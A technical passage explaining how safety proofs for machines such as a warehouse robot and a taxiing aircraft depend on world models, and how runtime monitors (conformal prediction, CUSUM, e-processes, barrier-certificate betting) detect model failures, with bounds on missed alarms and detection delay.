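Total variation measures how wrong a model is. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that at every step the real distribution is within total variation η of the modelled one, whatever has happened before. The twin can then copy each real step with probability at least 1 − η and still follow the model. It copies all T steps with probability at least (1 − η)^T, and the real mission can end in harm without the twin only if some copy fails. Hence

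P(harm) ≤ ε + 1 − (1 − η)^T ≤ ε + ηT

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves this rate of growth for a broad class of random processes and shows that it can't be improved in general. *On maximal agreement couplings* (Völlering, 2016) proves that two processes can always be coupled so that they stay equal for as long as their distributions allow. Völlering also warns that the chance of continued agreement can fall sharply after conditioning on particular events, so conditioning on the monitor raising no alarm is no safer here than before.

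If the engineers allow model error to add 0.0001 to the probability of harm, a mission of 10,000 steps requires η to be at most 0.00000001. No ordinary test could confirm this. Even to show with 95% confidence that one specified event happens in fewer than one step in a hundred million, they would have to run about 30,000 missions without the event occurring.

### The gap between the proof and the monitor

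To see what this tolerance means physically, suppose a slightly worn tyre shifts the mean prediction error from zero to a constant s standard deviations and leaves its spread unchanged. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the shifted and the modelled noise, which measures how much evidence an average observation gives for the shift, is s²/2 per step. Over the mission's 10,000 steps, it adds up to 5,000s².

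By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the divergence. For the whole mission this bound is 50 times the shift s, so an allowance of 0.0001 covers shifts up to 0.000002. Applying the inequality to each step and adding the results would cover shifts only up to 0.00000002, because the sum doesn't account for how much the noise hides a small shift.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the natural logarithm of the evidence reaches 13. Even if the shift is there from the start, the average of this logarithm reaches 13 within the mission only if 5,000s² is at least 13, or s is above about 0.05. If one standard deviation is a centimetre, the proof covers shifts of up to 20 nanometres, while the monitor needs a shift of about half a millimetre. A tyre that shifts each step by a tenth of a millimetre is therefore not covered by the proof and will probably not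 trigger the monitor.

A result from Bian and Abate explains why there is a gap. Someone who watches a whole mission and guesses which of two equally likely models produced it is right with probability at most ½ + ½ × (total variation). The best guesser does hardly better than a coin toss at s = 0.000002 and is right 69% of the time at s = 0.01. The difference at s = 0.01 is too large to neglect in the general inequality, but far too small for a monitor to detect reliably if it must seldom raise false alarms.

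The general inequality is also loose, because it doesn't use the fact that harm is rare. For normal noise, the Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies which event of probability 0.0001 in the model becomes most likely after a shift of s. Its probability is then Φ(−3.72 + 100s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This stays below 0.0002 for shifts up to about 0.0018. The gap is now much narrower, but the monitor's limit is still nearly 30 times higher. At that limit, the worst event has a probability of about 0.9.

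### Proofs that tolerate a set of models

The engineers can cover the shifts in between by proving safety for a set of models. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) assumes the designer knows only an approximate noise distribution. It requires the certificate's condition to hold for every distribution in an "ambiguity set" around it, defined by a distance that depends on means and covariances. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) extends barrier functions to models that allow a set of next states.

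The robot's certificate extends easily. The engineers calculate the largest average rise of B over every shift between −s and s. The resulting bound holds even if the shift varies from step to step within that range. Keeping the exponent's factor of 0.3 gives these results:

| Largest tolerated shift | Bound with a lane of 8 | Lane needed to keep the bound at 0.000027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000027 | 8.0 |
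| 0.05 | 0.000029 | 8.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.0024 | 8.9 |
| 1 | Above 1, so useless | 11.0 |

Tolerating every shift up to 0.05 barely weakens the guarantee here. The general inequality couldn't show this because it has to hold for every possible event, including harmless ones such as "the errors are slightly positive on average". The certificate shows it by using the fact that the robot steers back towards the line. If the robot never corrected its course, 10,000 small shifts would add up and it would end the mission far from where it should be.

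The proved probability of harm rises quickly as the set of tolerated shifts grows. With a lane of 8, tolerating shifts up to 0.5 multiplies it by about 90. To avoid this increase, the robot needs more room or must drive more cautiously so that each step adds less noise. Wu and colleagues report that methods that protect against every possible disturbance are often too conservative and sometimes find no certificate. A failure as large as the oily floor is better left to the monitor.

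Widening the set also changes what the monitor should look for. If the proof covers shifts up to 0.5, a shift of 0.3 is no longer a model failure, and an alarm about it is a false alarm. But if the monitor also accepts every shift up to 0.5, a shift of 0.51 is hard to tell from a permitted one, and the gap reappears at the edge of the set. The engineers can close this gap by having the monitor accept only shifts up to 0.4. Every constant shift beyond the proof's limit then differs by more than 0.1 from anything the monitor accepts, so evidence grows by at least 0.005 per step and reaches 13 in about 2,600 steps or fewer, on average. However, the robot will sometimes stop for shifts between 0.4 and 0.5, which the proof already covers.

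## The miss term: model failures that raise no alarm

How often a monitor misses a model failure depends on what the proof assumes. If an assumption sets a hard limit on something the robot can measure, one measurement beyond the limit shows that the assumption has failed. If an assumption only describes how often errors of each size should occur, no single measurement can contradict it, and any usable monitor will miss some failures.

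### Limits that one measurement can check

The warehouse robot's proof assumes normally distributed noise, but the engineers could replace this statistical assumption with a hard limit on each prediction error. Each command halves the robot's distance from the line. If the robot starts on the line and every error is smaller than 4, it stays less than 8 from the line, because half of a distance below 8 plus an error below 4 is below 8. This argument involves no probability, so ε only has to cover mistakes in the proof, specification and code. With accurate sensors, a monitor that compares every error with 4 can't miss a violation.

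However, the robot would end 47% of missions early with nothing wrong, because under normal noise about one error in 16,000 is larger than 4. If the engineers widened the lane from 8 to 12, they could raise the limit to 6, and ordinary noise would then stop the robot in only one mission in 50,000. A hard limit is therefore practical for machines with room to spare.

For a more complicated machine, it may not be obvious which limits to check. A method called ModelPlex derives them from the safety proof, which shows that every possible run of the model is safe. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) explains the method and extends it to imperfect sensors and actuators. A hybrid system is a model that combines a computer's discrete decisions with continuous physical motion. During operation, the monitor checks whether at least one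 run of the model leads from each measurement to the next. Suppose that in the model a quantity x grows at the rate x² + x. It can then rise from 2 to 3 but not fall from 3 to 2, so such a fall would raise an alarm.

Searching a model's runs for one that matches a machine's movement would take too long while the machine is moving. ModelPlex proves in advance that an arithmetic formula guarantees such a run exists, so the machine only has to evaluate the formula. The safety proof therefore covers any movement that satisfies the formula. The formula also gives earlier warning than a direct check for danger. If a car's monitor only checked whether another car was within a foot, a collision might already be inevitable when it raised the alarm. The formula derived from the proof instead requires a stopping distance that depends on speed.

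### What sensor error leaves undetected

Real measurements are slightly wrong, so the monitor never receives the true state. Mitsch and Platzer assume that each sensor is off by at most a known amount Δ. The monitor raises an alarm only if no values within Δ of the measurements fit the model. It treats actuators similarly. For example, if the model allows a certain amount of wheel slip, the monitor checks whether any slip within that range would explain the movement.

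This makes the monitor more tolerant than the original limit. Suppose the warehouse robot's position measurements can be off by up to 0.2. Each prediction error is calculated from the new position and half of the previous one, so the measured error can differ from the true error by up to 0.3. The monitor must accept a measured error of 4.3, because the true error could be 4.0, which the model allows. But the true error could also be 4.6. For the proof to cover everything that the monitor accepts, the lane has to be 9.2 wide on each side instead of 8. In the general theorem, the controller must likewise keep the machine safe for every true state that fits the measurements, while the monitor only needs to find one such state that fits the model.

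A monitor that only compares each measurement with the previous one can also miss slow drift, because the true value can move a little at every step without raising an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer prove that after n steps the true value can be up to 2Δ(n + 1) away from its value in the model, where Δ is the maximum measurement error. In their example, one aircraft measures the speed of another, which the model assumes is constant at 0.5, and each measurement can be off by 0.1. After nine steps, the true speed can differ from the modeled speed by up to 2.0, four times the modeled speed.

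Their monitor keeps track of the range of true values that fit all the measurements so far. Suppose each measurement can be off by up to 0.1, and the first two are 0.42 and 0.58. The first means the true speed is between 0.32 and 0.52, and the second means it is between 0.48 and 0.68, so it must be between 0.48 and 0.52. If the next measurement is 0.65, the speed would have to be at least 0.55, which is outside that range, so the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor that only compared 0.65 with 0.58 would have accepted it.

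With a monitor of this type, the miss term shrinks to the probability that a sensor is off by more than Δ. Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion, which compares several sensors, to detect faulty ones and correct outlying measurements. Their guarantee also covers little of the damage done before an alarm. A wrong command can be replaced before it reaches the motors, but a floor with too little grip can be detected only after the robot has moved wrongly. Their theorem about such violations shows that the fallback would have kept the machine safe if it had taken over when the violation began.

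### Statistical assumptions always allow misses

Any finite sequence of prediction errors could occur under the robot's original assumption of normally distributed noise, and the same sequence could occur if a worn tyre had shifted the mean. A monitor can therefore only estimate which explanation is more plausible. If it must also avoid false alarms in most ordinary missions, it will sometimes miss a failure.

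The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the lowest possible miss rate. Suppose the engineers accept false alarms in one mission in ten, and a worn tyre shifts the mean by 0.01 standard deviations from the first step. Even a monitor designed for this shift would miss at least 61% of such failures. The limit is also 61% for a shift of 0.1 that begins 100 steps before the end of the mission, because the total evidence is the same. For a shift of 0.05 from the first step, the lowest possible miss rate is about 0.0001.

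Many of the failures in the 61% would do no harm, since a shift of 0.01 barely affects the robot's ability to stay in its lane. The worrying failures are dangerous and hard to detect. One example is a camera that gives the wrong position in poor light, because the robot may have no other way to measure its position. The proof might assume a hard limit on the camera's error, but the robot can't check this limit without its true position to compare against.

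### Setting the threshold from recorded failures

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone address this problem in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. In their main example, a neural network estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. The proof assumes that the estimate is within a chosen tolerance of the true position, and a fault occurs when it is not. The monitor can't measure the error, but it has an anomaly score that tends to be higher when the image looks unlike the ones the network learned from.

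The researchers use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold by ranking a new observation among recorded ones. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run a number of missions with equipment that knows the true position, and find the first step in each mission at which the estimate is outside the tolerance.
2. Record the anomaly score at that step. The scores from all the missions that had a fault form the set A, and |A| is the number of scores in it.
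3. During operation, compare each new score with the scores in A, and raise an alarm unless the new score is among roughly the lowest fraction δ of them.

Suppose A contains 99 scores and δ is 0.05. The rule raises an alarm whenever a score is above the fifth lowest in A. If a future fault comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the fault only if its score is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5%. In general, the miss rate is at most δ + 1/(|A| + 1), where the second term allows for the limited number of recorded faults.

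The argument works for any anomaly score, though a good score produces fewer false alarms. If the score were pure noise, the miss rate would still be at most 6% in this example, but the monitor would raise an alarm at about 95% of steps and the aircraft would hardly move.

Scores at neighbouring steps are strongly related, which would normally complicate a guarantee for a whole mission. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the first faulty step of each mission. An alarm at that step counts as a detection, and an earlier alarm can only prevent a miss, so they don't need to know how scores at different steps are related.

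### Why the guarantee has no delay term

The full theorem states that the aircraft stays safe for the whole mission with probability at least

1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1) − TV

where TV is the total variation between faults during calibration and faults during operation. It includes no detection delay or reaction time, for two reasons.

An alarm counts as a miss if it comes even one step after the fault. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. Sinha and colleagues have it make two plans at every step, both starting with the same command. One continues the mission, and the other leads to a recovery set, a set of states in which the machine can stay safe without the camera, such as standing still on the runway. This fallback plan must work for every disturbance the model allows and every estimation error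 within the tolerance. If the alarm comes at the first faulty step, the fallback plan from the previous step still works, because the controller based it on a reliable estimate.

In simulations, a drone had to cross a road and, if its vision failed, land off the road. Using the two plans, it slowed down before the road until it had found a way to reach the far side even without vision. With a second controller, which started looking for a fallback only after the vision had failed, the drone crash-landed on the road. The researchers gave the drone a perfect monitor, so these simulations tested only the planning.

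Of the four kinds of harm, proof harm and fallback harm are zero here, and delay harm is counted as miss harm. This depends on disturbances staying within known limits and the remaining sensors always being accurate. The method therefore protects against a failing camera but, like a Simplex switch, does not protect against oil on the floor.

### The taxiing test

Sinha and colleagues tested the monitor in a realistic flight simulator. They trained the neural network on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, then exposed it to darkness, rain, snow, blur and image noise. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the runway's centre line, and an error of more than 1.3 metres in position or 7 degrees in heading counted as a fault. The fallback was to brake to a halt.

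They used 100 runs to calibrate the monitor and 900 to test it. The measured miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit for every tolerance they tried. When the tolerance, including δ and the correction for the number of faults, was 5%, the false alarm rate was close to zero. At 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of the runs in which the monitor triggered the fallback would have failed without it. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, because an estimate can be outside the tolerance without the aircraft leaving the runway.

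The theorem's bound is higher than necessary because its last step replaces the probability of a fault with 1. In the simulations, only about one run in three had degraded images. If faults happened only in those runs, a 10% miss rate would mean an undetected fault in about 3% of all runs. For the warehouse robot, with p = 0.01, the same step makes the miss term a hundred times too large.

### When the failures change

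The total variation (TV) term accounts for the difference between recorded faults and future ones. Suppose the warehouse engineers calibrate the monitor on oil spills, but one in five real failures comes from a worn tyre and produces scores unlike any they recorded. The TV is then at least 0.2, and the guaranteed limit on the miss rate rises by the same amount. The limit has to rise this much because, in the worst case, the monitor misses every worn tyre.

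Sinha and colleagues state that TV can't be tightly bounded without further assumptions. TV compares the distribution of recorded faults with that of faults that haven't happened yet, and no amount of calibration data can rule out a new type that makes up a fifth of future faults. The engineers could estimate TV later by recording faults during operation, but by then the robot would have been running without a known miss rate. An attacker who chooses the faults could make TV as large as possible.

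TV disappears from the guarantee if conditions stay the same and the calibration runs use the same controller, with a supervisor that knows the true position and triggers the fallback at the first fault. To see why, compare each real mission with a supervised twin that has the same noise. The two are identical until the first alarm, so whenever the monitor misses a fault in the real mission, it also raises no alarm at the first fault in the twin. The calibration limits how often this happens in the twin, and therefore how often the monitor misses a fault in the real mission. Sinha and colleagues instead argue that faults in calibration and operation have the same distribution under these conditions. This isn't strictly true of the distributions in their theorem, because the one for operation includes only faults that no earlier alarm has prevented, and those may tend to have lower scores.

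### How many failures the engineers need to record

Let m be the miss rate that the engineers want to guarantee. The limit δ + 1/(|A| + 1) can only be as low as m if |A|, the number of recorded faults, is more than 1/m − 1. With fewer faults, the monitor has to raise an alarm at every step to meet this guarantee. For m = 0.0001, the engineers need about 10,000 recorded faults. At one model failure per hundred missions, collecting them takes about a million missions, all with equipment that measures the robot's true position.

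The requirement is more reasonable when the bound includes p. If p = 0.01, a miss rate of 1% limits undetected failures to 0.0001 per mission, which equals ε. Checking that miss rate takes about 100 recorded failures, or 10,000 missions.

These figures describe the miss rate averaged over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, so an unlucky set could give a worse monitor. Suppose they set the threshold at the lowest of n recorded scores. The true miss rate exceeds q only if none of the n recorded failures came from the lowest-scoring fraction q of all failures. The probability of this is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 5% when q is 3/n. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n, although on average it is only 1/(n + 1).

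Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also applies to testing a finished monitor. If a monitor detects all of n independent failures, the engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 3/n. A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

| Miss rate | Undetected failures per mission at p = 0.01 | Recorded failures needed for the average | Recorded failures needed for 95% confidence |
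|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0005 | 20 | 60 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 0.000001 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

Recording one failure takes a hundred missions on average, so recording the roughly 300 needed for 95% confidence in a 1% miss rate takes about 30,000 missions. The engineers could collect failures much faster by pouring oil on a test floor, but the guarantee would then apply only to the spills they staged, and the difference between those and real failures would again be an unknown TV. A practical compromise might be to stage the failures the engineers know about and use real missions to find others.

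### Alerts that come too late to count

Some researchers define a miss by when the harm occurs instead of when the model fails. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for test pilots, who fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is still uncertain. The monitor should warn the pilot to abandon a manoeuvre before the aircraft exceeds a safety limit of 0.5 g of sideways acceleration. An alert counts only if it comes at least 0.25 seconds before the aircraft exceeds the limit, because the pilot needs time to react. If the only alert comes 0.1 seconds before, it is a miss.

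If the required warning time equals the reaction time d, this definition counts as misses exactly the cases in which harm comes before the fallback is effective. These cases include proof harm, miss harm and delay harm, so the engineers only have to add fallback harm to the bound and don't have to estimate the detection delay separately. Suppose a monitor failed to give five steps' warning in 5% of the missions in which the unmonitored warehouse robot would injure someone. The probability of harm before an effective fallback would then be 0.0091 × 0.05, or about 0.00046.

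The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead from its last three readings. It then compares how close the prediction is to the nearest unsafe example and to the nearest safe one, and conformal prediction sets the alert threshold. Feldman and colleagues trained it on ten sets of 50 simulated unsafe flights and tested it on 500 more flights. The measured miss rate stayed below the target at every target rate they plotted. With 50 unsafe flights, the lowest target that doesn't require constant alerts is 1/51, or about 2%.

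They also compared it with simpler monitors. One that used only the current sideways acceleration raised more false alarms during safe flights, which suggests that the prediction step helps. The only alternative their method failed to beat was a monitor that applied the 0.5 g limit to the predicted acceleration. Its measured miss rate was slightly above the target, which they attribute to averaging over a small number of trained monitors. They expect their method to be more useful where the safety limit is too complicated to express as a formula.

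All of these flights were simulated, and the test aircraft were drawn from the same range of possible aircraft as the training aircraft, so TV was zero by design. Simulation makes unsafe examples easy to produce, and generating 10,000 of them would be feasible. However, the guarantee applies to a real aircraft only if it behaves like a random draw from the simulated range. The simulator is a second world model, and the monitor's miss rate now depends on it just as the safety proof depends on the first.

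### Monitoring several assumptions together

Most proofs depend on more than one assumption. The warehouse robot's proof might assume both good grip and an accurate position sensor. The simplest approach is to give each assumption its own monitor and add up the probabilities of a missed failure. The sum is a valid upper bound even if the failures are related, but each monitor uses only its own evidence, so two mildly worrying readings can't combine to trigger an alarm.

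Ruchkin and colleagues instead combine the monitors' confidences, which are their estimates of the probability that each assumption holds. If the proof depends on two assumptions, one way to do this is to multiply their confidences. Suppose the alarm goes off when confidence falls below 0.85, and both monitors report 0.9. Neither report would set off the alarm alone, but their product, 0.81, does. Ruchkin and colleagues also tried a weighted average, which doesn't suit assumptions that must all hold, because high confidence in one can hide low confidence in another. Two other methods learn from data how the monitors' outputs relate to the assumptions, so they need recordings of all the monitors running together.

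Multiplying confidences gives the exact probability only if the assumptions are independent and each monitor is perfectly calibrated. Under weaker conditions, Ruchkin and colleagues prove a lower limit. If the product is x and the two monitors' calibration errors are at most e₁ and e₂, both assumptions hold with probability at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂), as long as neither factor is negative. For example, if the product is 0.9 and each error is at most 0.05, both assumptions hold with probability at least 0.72.

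Their Theorem 1 bounds the probability that the machine stays safe once the assumptions have been violated. The bound is the largest chance that a behaviour is safe although the model can't produce it, plus the largest chance that a behaviour is safe although it falls outside the assumptions within the model. If this sum is small, violations nearly always lead to accidents, so an alarm about a violation is seldom needless. The theorem doesn't bound how often the monitor misses a violation, and a small sum makes each miss more dangerous.

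Ruchkin and colleagues measured this quantity in two simulated systems, an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill and the pipeline-following underwater vehicle. When the assumptions were violated, the car still succeeded 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe 6% of the time.

Their Theorem 7 is more relevant to the miss term. It concerns overconfidence, meaning how far the reported confidence can exceed the true probability. If the monitor is overconfident about the assumptions by at most e, it is also overconfident about safety by at most e, because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever its confidence is below c. Then, whenever it is silent, the probability that an assumption is violated is at most 1 − c + e. The miss rate is a different quantity, the probability of silence given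 a violation. But the probability that the monitor is silent and an assumption is violated at a particular moment is also at most 1 − c + e, and engineers can use this bound without knowing how often the model fails.

For the limit to be useful, e has to be very small. With the product method, the measured overconfidence about safety was roughly 0.18 in both systems. Even with c at 0.99, the limit would be 0.19 for a single moment, which is too high to be useful for a robot whose model fails in only one mission in a hundred. The combined monitors still distinguished safe cases from unsafe ones better than either monitor alone. Given one random safe case and one random unsafe case from the car, the product was higher for the safe one 78% of the time, compared with 70% and 67% for the separate monitors.

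Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. This eliminated the measured overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car, because one of the car's two monitors became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was above 90%. A monitor with a high threshold is silent only at those confidence levels, so any misses would occur there. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest that confidence monitoring may work better as an early warning than as the final check on safety.

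## The delay term: harm between model failure and a working fallback

After the warehouse robot's world model fails, the monitor usually has to collect evidence over many steps to detect the failure, and the robot can injure someone in the meantime. The delay depends mainly on how far the measurements depart from the model's predictions, and a dangerous failure may change the measurements very little.

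### Evidence as a running product

Suppose the engineers want to detect a failure that shifts the robot's mean prediction error from 0 to s, in standard deviations of the modelled noise. After each error w, the monitor calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of w after the shift divided by its density in the model. For normal noise the ratio is

exp(sw − s²/2)

With s = 1, an error of 2 is about 4.5 times as likely after the shift as before it, while an error of 0 is 0.61 times as likely. The monitor starts at 1 and multiplies by each of these ratios, so the product measures the total evidence for a shift.

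While the model holds, each ratio averages exactly 1, and so does the product. The product is therefore an e-process, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value never exceeds 1 while the hypothesis being tested is true, no matter when one stops. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the model at fair odds.

Ville's inequality turns this property into a limit on false alarms, by the same argument as for the barrier certificate. If the model holds, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, the evidence has at most a 1 in 50 chance of reaching 50 during a mission. Because this limit covers the whole mission, the monitor can check the evidence after every step without weakening the limit.

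Ville's inequality limits only false alarms. A monitor that kept the evidence at 1 regardless of the measurements would satisfy it for any α but miss every failure. An engineer therefore can't infer a monitor's miss rate or detection delay from the fact that it is valid "at level 2%".

### Why a test that starts with the mission fails

The simplest monitor sets the evidence to 1 at the start of the mission and raises an alarm when it reaches 50. If the mean has shifted by s from the first step, the natural logarithm of the evidence rises by s²/2 per step on average. This is the information rate, the Kullback-Leibler divergence per observation. The logarithm must reach ln 50, about 3.9, to raise the alarm, which takes about 8 steps for s = 1.

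While the model holds, however, the logarithm falls by s²/2 per step. Suppose a shift of s = 1 comes at step 5,000, when the logarithm is at about −2,500. The logarithm then rises by half a unit per step, so the monitor needs about 5,000 more steps to raise an alarm, and by then the mission is over. For a smaller shift, the logarithm both falls and recovers more slowly, so the recovery still takes about as long as the robot had driven before the failure.

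Averaged over all the times the model could fail, the probability of harm before the fallback takes effect is about 0.0080 per mission, compared with 0.0090 without any monitor. The 2% limit on false alarms holds throughout, so a test of false alarms alone would not reveal the problem.

### Restarting the test

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this loss by never letting old evidence count against a new failure. Its statistic after step n is

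Cₙ = max(Cₙ₋₁, 0) + ln(likelihood ratio at step n)

and it raises an alarm when Cₙ reaches a threshold b. This is equivalent to starting a new test at every step and following whichever test has the most evidence.

Starting 10,000 tests in a mission creates 10,000 opportunities for a false alarm. By Ville's inequality, each test reaches the threshold with probability at most e^(−b) if the model holds, so the probability that any of them does is at most 10,000 × e^(−b). To keep this bound at 2%, b has to be ln 500,000, or about 13.1. The 2% limit accounts for 3.9 of this, and the other 9.2 is ln T, which is needed because we don't know when the model will fail. Whether 2% is a sensible limit depends on the consequences of false alarms.

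The Shiryaev-Roberts test adds up the evidence from all the starting times instead of taking the largest. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the sum as the wealth of a gambler who puts in a dollar at every step. The bets are fair while the model holds, so the gambler's average wealth at the first false alarm equals the average number of dollars put in. If the alarm requires a wealth of $500,000, the mean time to a false alarm is therefore at least 500,000 steps, or 50 missions. CUSUM with the same threshold never raises an alarm earlier, so this lower bound applies to it too.

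The engineers could also divide a single dollar equally among the 10,000 possible starting times. The total is then an ordinary e-process with an alarm threshold of 50. But the share that starts when the model fails is 1/10,000 of a dollar, so it has to grow by a factor of 500,000 to reach 50 on its own. The logarithm of that factor is again 13.1.

### Lorden's result

These methods all need roughly b divided by the information rate, because the evidence has to climb to b and rises by s²/2 per step. In 1971 Gary Lorden showed that, when false alarms are rare, no method can do much better. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains, he required the mean time to a false alarm to be at least γ. He then measured the delay in the worst case, over every moment at which the change could come and every history that could precede it. As γ grows, the smallest possible worst-case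 delay approaches

ln γ / (information rate)

and CUSUM achieves it. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), which gives this formula for CUSUM, adds that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ. This requires the engineers to know the distribution of the errors both before and after the change.

Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the threshold, or about 5 steps of delay for s = 1. The information rate has a much larger effect, since halving the shift quadruples the delay.

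| Shift s | Information rate per step | Average delay in steps | Harm before the fallback is effective, per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 26 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 105 | 0.0010 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 655 | 0.0047 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2,620 | 0.0085 |
| No monitor | | | 0.0090 |

The last column uses the running example's values of p, h and d, and includes miss harm and delay harm. For s = 0.1, about 0.0017 of the total is miss harm, which comes from failures that happen so late that the mission ends before the alarm.

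The table assumes that all the shifts are equally dangerous. This is realistic because a shift can be dangerous even if it causes only small prediction errors. A bald tyre, for example, may hardly disturb steady driving on a dry floor but still make the robot slide whenever it swerves around someone. With the same limit on false alarms, the monitor prevents about 97% of the harm that would follow a model failure when s = 1, but only about 5% when s = 0.1.

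The figures for small shifts are somewhat pessimistic because adding up the false alarm probabilities of 10,000 overlapping tests counts the same unlucky run of errors many times. By a standard approximation for CUSUM, a threshold of about 7.7 would be enough to keep false alarms below 2% of missions for s = 0.1. This would shorten the average delay to about 1,400 steps. But the probability of harm would still be about 0.0071, so a better threshold does not make the faint failure safe. The engineers would do better to add a sensor that responds more strongly to tyre wear.

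### A simulation with two sizes of failure

Information rates also matter for monitors that only count successes and failures. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated an AI system that receives 2,000 tasks in sequence. The system fails on 2% of tasks at first, and on either 20% or 8% from task 1,000 onwards. The monitor uses an e-process with a 5% limit on false alarms. After an alarm, a fallback that fails 1% of the time handles the remaining tasks. deVadoss ran 2,000 simulations for each of the two higher failure rates.

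When the rate rose from 2% to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream, after 55 tasks on average. When it rose from 2% to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in only 45% of streams, after 490 tasks on average. Each task provides about 0.30 units of information for detecting the rise to 20% and 0.053 for the rise to 8%, so the smaller rise is nearly six times harder to detect. The average of 490 understates the difficulty because it excludes the streams that ended without an alarm.

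With the larger change, the monitor reduced the average number of failures per stream from 219.9 to 40.6. Of the remaining failures, about 20 came before the change, 11 came during the delay (20% of 55), and about 9 came from the fallback. With the smaller change, the monitor reduced failures only from 100.2 to 84.1. All the data were synthetic, and the failure rate changed abruptly and then stayed constant, which is the easiest kind of change for these methods.

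### When the engineers don't know the shift

The likelihood ratio requires a guess about what the failure will look like. Suppose the engineers design CUSUM for a shift of 1 but the true shift is s. The logarithm of the ratio then changes by s − 0.5 per step on average. If the true shift is 2, the logarithm grows by 1.5 per step instead of the best possible 2, and the alarm comes slightly late. If the true shift is 0.1, it falls by 0.4 per step, and the monitor will almost certainly miss the failure. A shift in the opposite direction also makes it fall.

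One remedy is to divide the initial capital among several guesses. With ten equal shares, the capital on the best guess has to grow by another factor of ten, which adds 2.3 to the threshold. Another remedy is to choose each stake based on the errors observed so far. The limit on false alarms still holds, because no strategy for choosing stakes can make a fair game profitable on average.

Two recent methods bet directly against a barrier certificate's main condition, that its value B does not rise on average. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, multiply the evidence at each step by

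1 + λ × (increase in B)

where λ ≥ 0 is the stake. If B doesn't rise on average, this factor averages at most 1, so the product is an e-process. The stake must also be at most 1/B, because B can fall to zero and the evidence must not become negative. This approach needs no description of the failed behaviour. It also ignores changes that leave the certificate valid, which matters because alarms about harmless changes are a nuisance.

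Cao and colleagues choose the stake by comparing the sum of recent changes in B with the sum of their squares, giving older values less weight. If the first sum is negative, the stake is zero, so the monitor stops betting while B is falling. This avoids most of the losses that ruin a fixed test before a late failure.

They tested this on a simulated oscillator by adding noise from step 100 of a 400-step run, which invalidated the oscillator's certificate. With adaptive stakes, the alarm rate exceeded the permitted 5% for 79.9% of the starting positions, compared with 17.9% for a fixed betting rule. They attribute the difference mainly to fixed bets losing evidence before the noise begins.

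In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) handle late failures by keeping part of the monitor's initial dollar of capital in reserve. At regular intervals the monitor uses some of the reserve to open a new account, which has no earlier losses. The amounts shrink in a fixed sequence that adds up to the initial dollar, so the reserve never runs out and the monitor needs no fixed horizon.

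Giacobbe and colleagues also prove a limit on the delay, under stated conditions. They scale the scores that the monitor bets on to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the average score is at least e at every step after the failure, and an account with capital ρ bets a constant stake of e/2. With a false alarm limit of δ, the monitor then raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − g within

(8/e²) × ln(1/(δρg))

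steps. Halving the violation again makes the delay four times as long, while a smaller starting capital adds only a logarithm.

The experiments are consistent with this. Giacobbe and colleagues weakened the feedback of a simulated controller and tested three monitors in 50 runs each. When the controller lost 20% of its feedback, all three monitors raised an alarm in every run, with median delays between 1,349 and 2,264 observations. When it lost 5%, each monitor raised an alarm in only 12 to 19 of its 50 runs, although the violation lasted throughout. The average score was a quarter as large with the 5% loss, so the formula predicts delays about 16 times as long.

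No betting strategy was best for every failure. When the violation was present from the start, weighting all past scores equally gave a median delay of 2,126 observations, which no other strategy beat. When the violation began late, equal weighting took 3,204 observations to detect it, while a strategy that gave more weight to recent scores took 575. For a building's heating system, where violations happened only in certain states, the only strategy that worked gave more weight to scores from similar states.

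Some failures provide too little information for any of these methods to detect them reliably. In *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, Kiefer and Sistla (2016) show that two random processes whose internal states a monitor can't observe may behave differently and still be impossible to tell apart reliably from a single run, however long it lasts. For example, two models of the robot might differ only in how often the wheels slip at the first step, so observing later steps doesn't help. When two processes can be told apart, they construct a monitor whose expected delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

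### The race between the alarm and the harm

To turn a delay into a probability of harm, the engineers must work out how often harm occurs before the detection delay and the reaction time d have passed.

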